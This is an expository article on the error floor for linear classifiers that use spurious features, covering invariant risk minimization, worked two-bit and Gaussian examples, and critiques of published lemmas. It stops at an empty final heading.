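# The error floor for linear classifiers that use spurious features

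## Environments, invariant features, spurious features and zero-one error

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, for example "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and the usual theory assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. This assumption often fails, as when a hospital buys software trained on another hospital's X-rays or an ecologist moves a camera to a new hillside. Research on out-of-distribution generalization studies how classifiers behave after such a change. One of its central problems is the spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in some settings but leads to wrong predictions in others. In the standard mathematical models of this problem, no classifier can keep its error below a certain level, called the error floor, in every setting.

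### Cows, camels and camera traps

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach low training error by labeling green images as cows and beige images as camels, and then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. A rule based on the animal's shape would have worked on both the training images and the beach picture.

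This thought experiment has an empirical precedent. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists the tags that a commercial image-recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. The service tagged the animal in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For one beach photograph, its top five tags included no animal, and for the other, the closest tag was "mammal". *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) attributes a trained cow-and-camel classifier to Beery et al., but their paper contains no camels.

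Beery and colleagues measured error on pictures from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of test images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new locations. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the background probably explains only part of the increase. Researchers still use the photographs to test performance at new locations, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

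### Environments and features

An environment is one data distribution over inputs and labels, such as the X-rays and diagnoses of one hospital. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two other examples: data from ten countries, where each country is an environment, and economic data, where each block of consecutive time is an environment. A model may be tested in environments it was not trained on, such as other countries or future years. The training environments form a set $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, which is a subset of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, the set of all environments that the problem allows.

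Keeping data from different environments separate preserves information that is lost when the data are shuffled together. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. Grass is a good predictor of cows in the pooled pictures, but separating them by country reveals that the percentage changes, which suggests that the link between grass and cows may not hold elsewhere.

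A feature is anything one can compute from the input. Ahuja and colleagues call a feature invariant if it carries some information about the label and the expected label, given the feature's value, is the same in every allowed environment. They call a feature spurious if that expected label changes between environments and the feature is informative in at least some of them. In the cow example, animal shape is the invariant feature and background colour is the spurious one.

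Statisticians have an older meaning for "spurious": they apply it to any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that machine-learning researchers judge correlations by looser standards, such as whether they generalize to new data. A correlation can be spurious in either sense without being spurious in the other. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the relation is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Conversely, a disease may cause a symptom at a rate that differs between hospitals, which makes the symptom spurious by the definition above even though the relation is causal. For worst-case error, it matters only whether the relation changes, not why. Partly because the two meanings differ, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar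 and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word and write of "environmental" features instead.

### Linear classifiers and worst-case error

Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z_{inv}$ and $z_{spu}$ be the invariant and spurious features. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and answers with the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w_{inv}\cdot z_{inv} + w_{spu}\cdot z_{spu} + c)$$

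Here $w_{inv}$ and $w_{spu}$ are fixed weight vectors with one entry per feature, and $c$ is a constant. The classifier relies on the spurious features when $w_{spu}$ is not zero. Real inputs do not separate the invariant features from the spurious ones, so Ahuja and colleagues model the input $x$ as an invertible linear mixture of both. Any linear classifier on $x$ can be rewritten in the form above, so the weights it gives to each group are still well defined.

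The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average in environment $e$, written $R^e(f)$, is the error rate there. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 whether its score is slightly or very wrong. Training algorithms usually minimize a smoother loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, which also depends on the size of the score. In that case, $R^e(f)$ stands for the average of that loss.

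The worst-case error of a classifier is its highest error rate in any allowed environment:

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

The goal is to find the $f$ that minimizes this number, and the error floor is the smallest value that any $f$ can reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not aim to minimize the average error over environments because ordinary training already does that. The average error can also be low even when most of the diagnoses at one hospital are wrong.

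Without some limit on $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, every classifier has worst-case error 1. For any classifier $f$, we can construct an environment in which every input has the label opposite to the one $f$ predicts. As Ahuja and colleagues observe, $f$ has error 1 there. Tossing a coin for each input would do better, with error one half. More training data cannot help, because nothing connects the training environments to the constructed one.

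Theories of invariant learning therefore assume that some things stay the same across environments. Bühlmann requires that a change of environment neither act directly on the label nor alter the mechanism that links inputs to label. Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions on the other variables as long as the expected label, given its direct causes, stays the same and the label noise stays within a finite range. For classification, Ahuja and colleagues assume that a fixed linear rule on the invariant features gives a provisional label, which random noise then flips with probability $q < 1/2$. The rule and $q$ are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the features may change arbitrarily. A classifier identical to the rule has error $q$ in every environment. A hospital with its own definition of pneumonia would violate these assumptions.

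### Empirical and invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training goes by the name empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the classifier with the lowest total loss over the training environments:

$$\min_{f} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$$

The minimum is over every classifier $f$ that the method can represent. With equal amounts of data from each environment, this minimization is the same as pooling the data and minimizing the average loss. The formula has no term that distinguishes the shape of a cow from the grass under it, so either one receives weight if that lowers the loss.

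Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, keeps the sum and adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } v \text{ and all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The representation $\Phi$ maps the input to features, and $w$ is a classifier on those features, so $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. The letter $v$ stands for any classifier on the same features. The constraint therefore requires a single $w$ to achieve the lowest loss in each training environment separately. Without this constraint, the problem reduces to ERM.

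With the squared or logistic loss, the best prediction from a set of features depends on the expected label given those features. One $w$ can therefore be best in every training environment only if that expected label is the same in all of them, which is the definition of an invariant feature applied only to the training environments. If $\Phi$ retains the grass, the best prediction differs between the two countries, and the constraint rules $\Phi$ out. Solving the problem exactly is hard because each constraint contains its own optimization. In practice, IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty that measures how far a fixed $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

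Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that invariance found in a few training environments would carry over to unseen environments. They argued that minimizing the worst loss over the training environments gives good predictions only for conditions between those in the training data, whereas learning invariances allows extrapolation. They proved a version of this for linear regression when the training environments are numerous and different enough. They had no proof for the nonlinear case, but took their experiments as a sign that two environments would often be enough. Later work found that their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), can fail even on very simple problems.

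### Fully and partially informative invariant features

The incentive to use a spurious feature depends on how much information about the label the invariant features lack. Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if, once their values are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. They call them partially informative if it adds some in at least one environment.

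Clear photographs labeled by people are a common example of fully informative invariant features. The annotator writes "cow" because of the animal, so someone who knows the animal's shape learns nothing more about the label from the grass. The grass can still be strongly correlated with the label, but in the terms of *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025), its information may be redundant but is never unique. The invariant features remain fully informative even if the annotator mislabels one picture in fifty, whatever the background, which produces label noise of $q = 0.02$.

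Chest X-rays are an example of the partially informative case. A shadow on the lung often leaves the diagnosis in doubt, and knowing which hospital took the image can improve the guess. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. A neural network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

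To test how this affected diagnosis, they assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% of the patients in each set having pneumonia. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. Each set is an environment in the sense above, and the hospital of origin helps predict pneumonia only when the cases are split unevenly. Networks trained on a set where one hospital had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other ranked new patients from the same mixture better than networks trained on the balanced set ranked new patients from theirs. That advantage did not carry over to images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

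When the invariant features are fully informative, the best classifier can ignore all other features without losing accuracy in any environment. When they are only partially informative, ignoring the spurious feature increases error in the environments where it helps. The increase can be large, because a spurious feature may carry more information about the label than the invariant features do. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore distinguish the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best use of the invariant features alone, from the Bayes classifier, which uses whatever is informative in a given environment to reach the lowest possible error there. Work on graph-structured data still uses the distinction between fully and partially informative invariant features, which *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) restates.

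### The two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits in an abstract version of Colored MNIST, a task in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$, which represents the digit's shape, disagrees with the label with probability 0.25 in every environment. The bit $X_2$, which represents the colour, disagrees with the label with probability $b$, which varies by environment. It is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in testing. Given the label, the two disagreements are independent.

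$X_1$ is invariant, $X_2$ is spurious, and the label noise is $q = 0.25$. The invariant feature is only partially informative, because $X_2$ depends on the label and can help identify cases in which $X_1$ doesn't match the label. If $X_2$ were a noisy copy of $X_1$ instead, $X_1$ would be fully informative.

The two simplest classifiers predict that the label equals one of the bits. Their error rates follow directly from the set-up:

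| Classifier | Training, b = 0.1 | Training, b = 0.2 | Testing, b = 0.9 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Follow X2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the training data, following $X_2$ gives an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for following $X_1$. Kamath and colleagues worked out the ERM solution for the squared loss. Its score is about 0.89 when both bits are $+1$, and about $-0.31$ when $X_1$ is $+1$ and $X_2$ is $-1$. Whenever the bits disagree, the score has the same sign as $X_2$, so the ERM solution follows $X_2$ and is wrong 90% of the time in testing.

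IRM instead keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$, because the expected label given $X_2 = +1$ is $1 - 2b$, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single prediction from $X_2$ is best in both. Given $X_1 = +1$, the expected label is 0.5 in both. IRM's error is therefore 0.25 in all three environments.

Someone who knew that $b$ was 0.9 could predict the opposite of $X_2$ and be wrong only 10% of the time, but the same rule would be wrong 90% of the time in the first training environment. Every classifier has an error of at least 0.25 in at least one of these three environments, so 0.25 is the example's error floor.

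## The proof of the error floor for linear classifiers

In the two-bit example, the error floor equals the label noise, $q = 0.25$. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the floor also equals the label noise in a much larger family of problems, in which the features are vectors of real numbers and their distribution can change arbitrarily between environments. They also proved that a linear classifier with any weight on the spurious features exceeds the floor in some environment if those features can take any value.

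Both proofs use the noise model from the previous section, whose labelling rule is

$$g^*(z) = \mathrm{sign}(w^*\cdot z_{inv}),$$

where $w^*$ is a fixed weight vector. The label is the rule's answer multiplied by a noise term $N$, which is $-1$ when the label is flipped and $+1$ otherwise:

$$Y = g^*(z)\cdot N, \qquad P(N=-1) = q < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The noise is independent of the invariant features in every environment. The invariant features are fully informative if the noise is independent of the invariant and spurious features taken together, and only partially informative if the noise depends on the spurious features in some environment.

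### The floor with fully informative invariant features

Take any classifier $f$ and any environment $e$, and let $\delta$ be the probability that $f$ and $g^*$ give different answers to an input from $e$. Where they agree, $f$ is wrong when the noise flips the label, which happens with probability $q$. Where they disagree, $f$ is wrong when the noise leaves the label alone, which happens with probability $1-q$. Both probabilities are the same for all feature values because the noise is independent of the features. The error rate is therefore

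$$R^e(f) = (1-\delta)\,q + \delta\,(1-q) = q + \delta\,(1-2q).$$

The factor $1-2q$ is positive because $q$ is below one half, so the error is at least $q$ and equals $q$ only if $\delta = 0$. With $q = 0.1$, for example, a classifier that departs from the rule on 5% of inputs has an error of $0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.14$.

Ahuja and colleagues obtain the bound slightly differently. Given the whole input, the label matches the rule with probability $1-q$, which is more than one half, so $g^*$ is the Bayes classifier in every environment. No classifier can have an error below $q$ in any of them, so none can have a worst-case error below $q$. The rule itself has error $q$ everywhere, which makes $q$ the floor:

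$$\min_f \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f) = q.$$

The argument also covers weaker assumptions about the noise. If the annotators at some hospitals make more mistakes than those at others, so that environment $e$ has its own noise level $q_e < 1/2$, the rule is still the best classifier in each environment, and the floor is the largest $q_e$. If annotators make more mistakes on faint shadows than on clear ones, the noise depends on the invariant features. The rule is still best as long as annotators label every kind of image correctly more than half the time. But its error then depends on the mix of images, and if the mix can change arbitrarily, the floor is the error rate on the kind that annotators mislabel most often.

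### The floor with partially informative invariant features

When the noise depends on the spurious features, a classifier can use them to find inputs whose labels have probably been flipped. Let $r$ be the probability that the label is flipped, given that $f$ and $g^*$ disagree. The same calculation now gives

$$R^e(f) = q + \delta\,(1-2r).$$

A classifier's error in an environment is below the floor $q$ exactly when $\delta > 0$ and $r > 1/2$. This means that the classifier sometimes departs from the rule, and most of its departures are on inputs with flipped labels. When the noise is independent of all the features, $r = q$, so the error cannot be below $q$.

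The worst-case floor survives because the set of allowed environments includes some in which the spurious features carry no information about the noise. Ahuja and colleagues pick one such environment, $e'$. The first proof applies there without change, so every classifier has an error of at least $q$ in $e'$, and hence a worst-case error of at least $q$. The labelling rule still has error $q$ in every environment, because it is wrong exactly when the noise flips the label. The floor is again $q$, but the two results differ in strength:

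$$\text{fully informative:}\quad R^e(f) \ge q \ \text{ for every } f \text{ and every } e,$$

$$\text{partially informative:}\quad \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f) \ge q \ \text{ for every } f.$$

In the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, $e'$ is the environment with $b = 0.5$, where the colour of the digit is unrelated to its label. The three environments in the example had $b = 0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.9$, so $e'$ was not among them. The floor was still 0.25 because pooling equal amounts of data from $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$ gives the same distribution as $b = 0.5$, and a classifier's error on the pooled data is the average of its errors on the two parts. Every classifier therefore has an average error of at least 0.25 over those two environments, and an error of at least 0.25 in at least one of them. In general, the floor holds if some mixture of the allowed environments makes the noise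 independent of the features.

If no mixture does so, the floor can be lower. Suppose $b$ could only be 0.1 or 0.2. A classifier that follows the colour would then have a worst-case error of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for one that follows the shape. In a single two-bit environment, the lowest error any classifier can reach is the smallest of 0.25 (follow the shape), $b$ (follow the colour) and $1-b$ (predict the opposite of the colour). For $b$ between 0.25 and 0.75, no classifier beats 0.25, even though the colour is informative except at $b=0.5$. A worst-case error below 0.25 is possible only if the allowed values of $b$ are all below 0.25 or all above 0.75.

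Other results on worst-case optimality depend on the allowed environments in the same way. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves an early version for the squared loss, in which the distribution of the outcome given a set of invariant variables is fixed and the other variables can change almost arbitrarily. The best prediction from the invariant variables then has the lowest worst-case loss of any continuous function. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) extends this theorem to a class of losses that covers classification, and to all measurable functions, which in practice include every classifier. The paper adds that the theorem does not settle worst-case optimality in the paper's own setting, where the choice of invariant variables does not determine which distributions are allowed.

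*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives a result in the opposite direction. A counterfactually invariant predictor is one whose output would stay the same if a chosen attribute of the input, such as the background, had been different. The best such predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss, because it discards some information that depends on both the label and the attribute, even if that information helps in every target environment. The two-bit example with $b$ restricted to 0.1 and 0.2 has the same structure, because the colour's reliability varies but the colour always predicts the label better than the shape does.

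### In every environment or in the worst one

No linear classifier can beat the floor in any environment in the fully informative case, but this does not carry over to the partially informative case. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, state as a lemma that the lowest error any linear classifier can achieve in any environment is $q$, and they intend their model to cover both cases. They assume only that the noise is independent of the invariant features, but their proof treats the noise as equally frequent where the classifier agrees with the rule and where it disagrees. This requires the noise to be independent of the spurious features too.

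The two-bit example is enough to refute the lemma in the partially informative case. Consider the classifier that predicts $+1$ only if both bits are $+1$. It is linear, since it can be written as

$$f(X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{sign}(X_1 + X_2 - 1),$$

and it gives the shape and the colour equal weight. If the label is $+1$, the classifier is wrong unless both bits match the label, which has probability $1 - 0.75(1-b) = 0.25 + 0.75b$. If the label is $-1$, it is wrong only when both bits are $+1$, which has probability $0.25b$. The two labels are equally likely, so its error rate is

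$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.75b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25b) = \frac{0.25+b}{2}.$$

This error rate is the average of the error rates of the two single-bit classifiers. Tossing a coin for each input to decide which bit to follow would give the same error rate.

| Classifier | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape, X1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
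| Follow the colour, X2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Plus only if both are plus | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Both classifiers that use the colour have an error below 0.25 at $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, but a higher error than the shape at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$. The formula with $r$ explains the difference. At $b = 0.1$, the mixed classifier disagrees with the shape on 15% of inputs, those with a positive shape and a negative colour. The shape does not match the label on three quarters of these inputs, so the error is $0.25 + 0.15 \times (1 - 1.5) = 0.175$. At $b = 0.5$, the mixed classifier disagrees with the shape on 25% of inputs, but the shape is wrong on only a quarter of them, so the error rises to 0.375.

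Li and Xie's experiment on Colored MNIST has the same noise levels as the two-bit example, and they write elsewhere in the paper that a classifier based on colour has a lower training risk than one based on the true feature, the digit's shape. This contradicts the lemma but not necessarily their main theorem. Their method first trains a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. It then resamples the training data until that classifier's predictions are unrelated to the label, and trains a second classifier on the resampled data. In the two-bit example, this resampling produces an environment with $b = 0.5$, where no classifier can have an error below the floor, so the lemma holds in the one environment where the method requires it.

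The weaker result means that someone choosing a classifier can't treat low error in training as evidence of low worst-case error. If $q$ is known, a test error below $q$ is even a warning sign, because only a classifier that uses spurious features can achieve it.

### The cost of a spurious weight

In the second half of their Theorem 3, Ahuja and colleagues use environments in which the spurious features take extreme values to prove that a linear classifier has to ignore those features, which the error floor alone does not show.

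Suppose that a linear classifier has $w_{spu} \ne 0$. Fix a value of $z_{inv}$ for which the labelling rule answers $+1$. Moving $z_{spu}$ a distance $t$ in the direction opposite to $w_{spu}$ lowers the classifier's score by $t\,\lVert w_{spu}\rVert$. The rule's answer does not change, because it depends only on $z_{inv}$. For large enough $t$, the score is negative and the classifier answers $-1$. (If the rule answers $-1$, the same argument works with the direction reversed.)

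Now consider an environment in which every input has exactly these feature values. The classifier and the rule disagree on all of them, so $\delta = 1$, and the error is

$$q + (1-2q) = 1-q.$$

An environment with only one possible input is artificial, but the proof also works for a small region around that point, as long as the classifier and the rule disagree throughout it. When the invariant features are fully informative, $1-q$ is also the highest error that any classifier can have, since $\delta$ cannot exceed 1. When they are only partially informative, the error can exceed $1-q$. For example, a classifier that follows the colour is wrong 90% of the time at $b = 0.9$, although $1-q$ is 0.75.

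For example, let the rule be $\mathrm{sign}(z_{inv})$ and the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(z_{inv} + 0.2\,z_{spu})$. At $z_{inv} = 1$, the score is $1 + 0.2\,z_{spu}$, which is negative when $z_{spu}$ is below $-5$. Suppose that in training, the spurious values of inputs with $z_{inv} = 1$ are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A value below $-5$ is then more than six standard deviations from the mean and occurs about once in a billion such inputs, so no realistic test on training data would reveal the problem. But in an environment where $z_{inv}$ is always 1 and $z_{spu}$ is always $-6$, the score is always $-0.2$. If $q = 0.1$, the classifier's error there is 0.9 and the rule's is 0.1. Reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.02 only moves the threshold from $-5$ to $-50$.

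The proof requires that the spurious features can reach such values. Ahuja and colleagues state the condition as a failure of support overlap, meaning that some environment contains spurious values not found in training. In the proof, they infer that the spurious values can change arbitrarily, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose that $z_{inv}$ is always 1 or $-1$, and that $z_{spu}$ lies between $-2$ and 2 in training and between $-3$ and 3 in testing. Support overlap fails, but the score $z_{inv} + 0.2\,z_{spu}$ always has the same sign as $z_{inv}$, because the spurious term is never larger than 0.6 in absolute value. The classifier therefore has error $q$ in every allowed environment despite its spurious weight. With a weight of 0.4, it would still match the rule throughout training but could disagree with it in testing, because the score changes sign when $z_{spu}$ has the opposite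 sign to $z_{inv}$ and exceeds 2.5 in absolute value.

The theorem therefore holds for unrestricted spurious values, as proved, but not as worded. This matters in practice because many real features are bounded. Pixel brightness, for example, has a minimum and a maximum. If the invariant features always give a clear answer and the classifier's weight on brightness is small enough, no beach can be bright enough to change the prediction.

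Even when spurious values are bounded, the spurious weight may have to be zero if the invariant features do not always separate the classes clearly. Li and Xie assume that both kinds of feature take values all around zero and that the two kinds are independent in the resampled environment, so every combination of values can occur there. Some inputs then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, where even a small spurious weight can change the classification. At $z_{inv} = 0.1$, for example, the score $z_{inv} + 0.2\,z_{spu}$ is negative when $z_{spu}$ is below $-0.5$. Li and Xie show that, under these conditions, a linear classifier can agree with the rule on every input only if its spurious weight is zero. The weight must therefore be zero if spurious values are unbounded or if there is no gap between the classes, but small weights can be harmless when the values are bounded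 and there is a gap.

### Where the proof needs linearity

The lower bound of $q$ holds for every classifier, including neural networks and decision trees, because the proof uses only the classifier's predictions, not the formula that produces them. The proof also covers randomized classifiers, provided that their randomness is independent of the label noise. In that case, $\delta$ is the probability of disagreement over both the inputs and the classifier's randomness.

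A linear classifier can reach the floor here because the labelling rule is linear in the invariant features and the input is an invertible linear mixture of all the features. (The mixture need not be invertible, as long as the invariant features can be recovered from it.) With a different labelling rule, the best linear classifier may do much worse. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two invariant bits where the noise-free label depends on whether the bits are equal. No linear classifier on two bits can reproduce this rule, so each one disagrees with it on at least one of the four combinations. If an environment can consist entirely of that combination, every linear classifier that ignores the spurious features has a worst-case error of at least $1-q$, while a nonlinear classifier can achieve $q$.

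The step from a nonzero spurious weight to an error of $1-q$ also needs linearity. A linear score keeps changing as the spurious value grows, so it eventually changes sign. A nonlinear score need not. If $z_{inv}$ is always 1 or $-1$, the classifier

$$f(z) = \mathrm{sign}\big(z_{inv} + 0.5\tanh(z_{spu})\big)$$

has a score that depends on the spurious feature at every point. Because the second term always lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, however, the answer never does. This classifier has error $q$ in every environment, no matter how extreme the spurious values become.

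A version of the result applies to all classifiers, and Ahuja and colleagues use it in another proof. If a classifier's answer differs from the rule's at even one possible input, the classifier has an error of $1-q$ in an environment concentrated on that input. For linear classifiers with unrestricted spurious values, a nonzero spurious weight guarantees that such an input exists. For other classifiers, using a spurious feature in the computation doesn't guarantee this, so one has to compare the classifier's answers with the rule's.

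### The floor with Gaussian features

Environments concentrated on a single extreme input are useful in a proof but unlikely in a hospital. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, use a model with more ordinary environments, in the course of a study of classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, and given the label $y$, the input has a normal distribution:

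$$x \mid y \ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big(y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal (the paper's "core signal"), and $\mu_s$ is the spurious one. The two vectors are orthogonal. Only $\theta$ varies between environments, from $+1$ to $-1$. The spurious signal points to the correct label at $\theta = 1$, is absent at $\theta = 0$, and points to the wrong label at $\theta = -1$.

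For a linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$, the error rate has an exact formula. The classifier is wrong when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is negative. This quantity is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\,w\cdot\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. If $Q(t)$ denotes the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the error is therefore

$$R^\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\,\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

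Let both signals have length 1, let $\sigma = 0.5$, and consider the weight vector $w = \mu_c + s\,\mu_s$, where $s$ is the spurious weight. The formula becomes

$$R^\theta = Q\!\left(\frac{2\,(1+\theta s)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

which gives the following error rates:

| Spurious weight s | θ = +1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
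| 1 | 0.002 | 0.079 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first environment, a spurious weight of 1 reduces the error from 2.3% to 0.2%. In the last, the same weight raises the error to 50% because the two signals cancel. A weight of 0.5 gives most of the improvement at $\theta = 1$ and raises the error much less at $\theta = -1$, but its worst-case error is still eight times the floor. The spurious weight also increases the error at $\theta = 0$, where the spurious direction contains only noise, which the classifier adds to its score.

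The floor of 0.023 plays the same role as $q$, but it comes from overlap between the invariant features of the two classes, not from flipped labels. Some inputs with label $+1$ look more like typical inputs with label $-1$. The overlap also explains why every nonzero spurious weight raises the worst-case error here, even though $\theta$ is bounded. There are always inputs near the boundary, and even a small change in the score changes the answer for some of them.

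Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, prove the corresponding floor for two groups of inputs, one in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and one in which it disagrees. These groups correspond to $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$. In their version, there is one feature of each kind, with means of size $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ and a standard deviation of 1. For a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, the number inside $Q$ for the worse group is at most $\mu_c$:

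$$\frac{w_c\,\mu_c - |w_s|\,\mu_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}} \ \le\ \mu_c.$$

Equality holds only if $w_s = 0$ and $w_c > 0$. The worst-group error is therefore at least $Q(\mu_c)$, and a linear classifier can reach this value only by ignoring the spurious feature.

Garg and colleagues compare this floor with the errors of two specialist classifiers, each built for one group. With $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 2$, the floor for a single classifier is 0.159, but each specialist has an error of 0.013 on its own group. They use this 14.6-percentage-point difference to motivate a tree-shaped neural network with separate branches for easy and hard inputs, and write that these branches remove the gap.

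In this Gaussian model, no classifier that uses only the input can remove the error floor. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, the spurious feature is independent of both the label and the invariant feature. The best classifier on the pooled data therefore uses the invariant feature alone and has an error of $Q(\mu_c)$. Every other classifier, linear or not, has an average error of at least $Q(\mu_c)$ over the two groups, and so at least that much in one of them. The same bound applies to the tree, because it also computes its answer from the input. The specialists do better only because they are given the group of each input.

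## What changes when error is counted by the zero-one loss

Because the zero-one loss ignores the size of a score, a spurious feature can affect every score without changing any error rate, as long as it never moves a score across zero. This is why small spurious weights were harmless in the earlier example with bounded spurious values.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the invariant part of the score is at least $c$ in absolute value for every input, and no vector of spurious values is longer than $B$. The spurious part of the score is then at most $\lVert w_{spu}\rVert B$ in absolute value, so every spurious weight vector shorter than $c/B$ gives the same predictions, and therefore the same zero-one loss, as a spurious weight of zero.

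### A two-dimensional example

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features that are each 0 or 1. In terms of cows and camels, $x_{inv} = 1$ is a cow's shape and $x_{spu} = 1$ is a grassy background. The two shapes are equally common, and the label always equals $x_{inv}$, so the label noise is zero. The background matches the shape with probability $p^e$, which is above one half in training and varies by environment. The classifiers under consideration answer "cow" when

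$$w_{inv}\,x_{inv} + w_{spu}\,x_{spu} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{inv}+w_{spu}) \ \ge\ 0.$$

Only four inputs are possible:

| Input | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | ½(w_inv + w_spu) |
| Cow on sand | 1 | ½(w_inv − w_spu) |
| Camel on grass | 0 | −½(w_inv − w_spu) |
| Camel on sand | 0 | −½(w_inv + w_spu) |

The classifier is right on all four inputs exactly when $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$. The weight pairs $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.9)$ therefore all have zero training error. They also satisfy IRM's constraint under the zero-one loss, even if the representation keeps both features, because no classifier can have an error below zero in any environment. Adding training environments does not help, because a new value of $p^e$ changes how often each of the four inputs occurs, and a classifier that is right on all four has zero error whatever their frequencies.

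According to the paper, only classifiers with $w_{spu} = 0$ minimize the worst-case error. Like the paper's general theorem, this holds only if the spurious feature can take any value at test time. How extreme the value must be to cause an error depends on $w_{spu}$. With weights $(1, 0.9)$, a cow's score turns negative when $x_{spu}$ falls below about $-0.06$, but with weights $(1, 0.1)$, $x_{spu}$ must fall below $-4.5$. Both classifiers have zero training error, so training error cannot be used to tell them apart.

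Squared loss does distinguish these classifiers. Among linear functions of the two features plus a constant, only $x_{inv}$ fits the 0-or-1 labels exactly on all four inputs. So if all four inputs occur in training, ERM with the squared loss gives the background no weight.

This depends on the invariant feature having only two values. Suppose instead that $z_{inv}$ is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$ with equal probability, that the label is its sign, and that $z_{spu}$ equals the label 90% of the time, regardless of the size of $z_{inv}$. The linear function with the lowest squared loss is then approximately

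$$0.295\,z_{inv} + 0.328\,z_{spu}.$$

The linear classifier fitted with the squared loss gives a negative score at $z_{inv} = 1$ and $z_{spu} = -1$, although the label is $+1$. It misclassifies 5% of the training data, while the sign of $z_{inv}$ alone misclassifies none. Large values of $z_{inv}$ cause these errors. A weight big enough to give a score near 1 at $z_{inv} = 1$ would give a score near 3 at $z_{inv} = 3$, and the squared loss penalizes that excess even though the prediction is right.

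### Squared loss in regression

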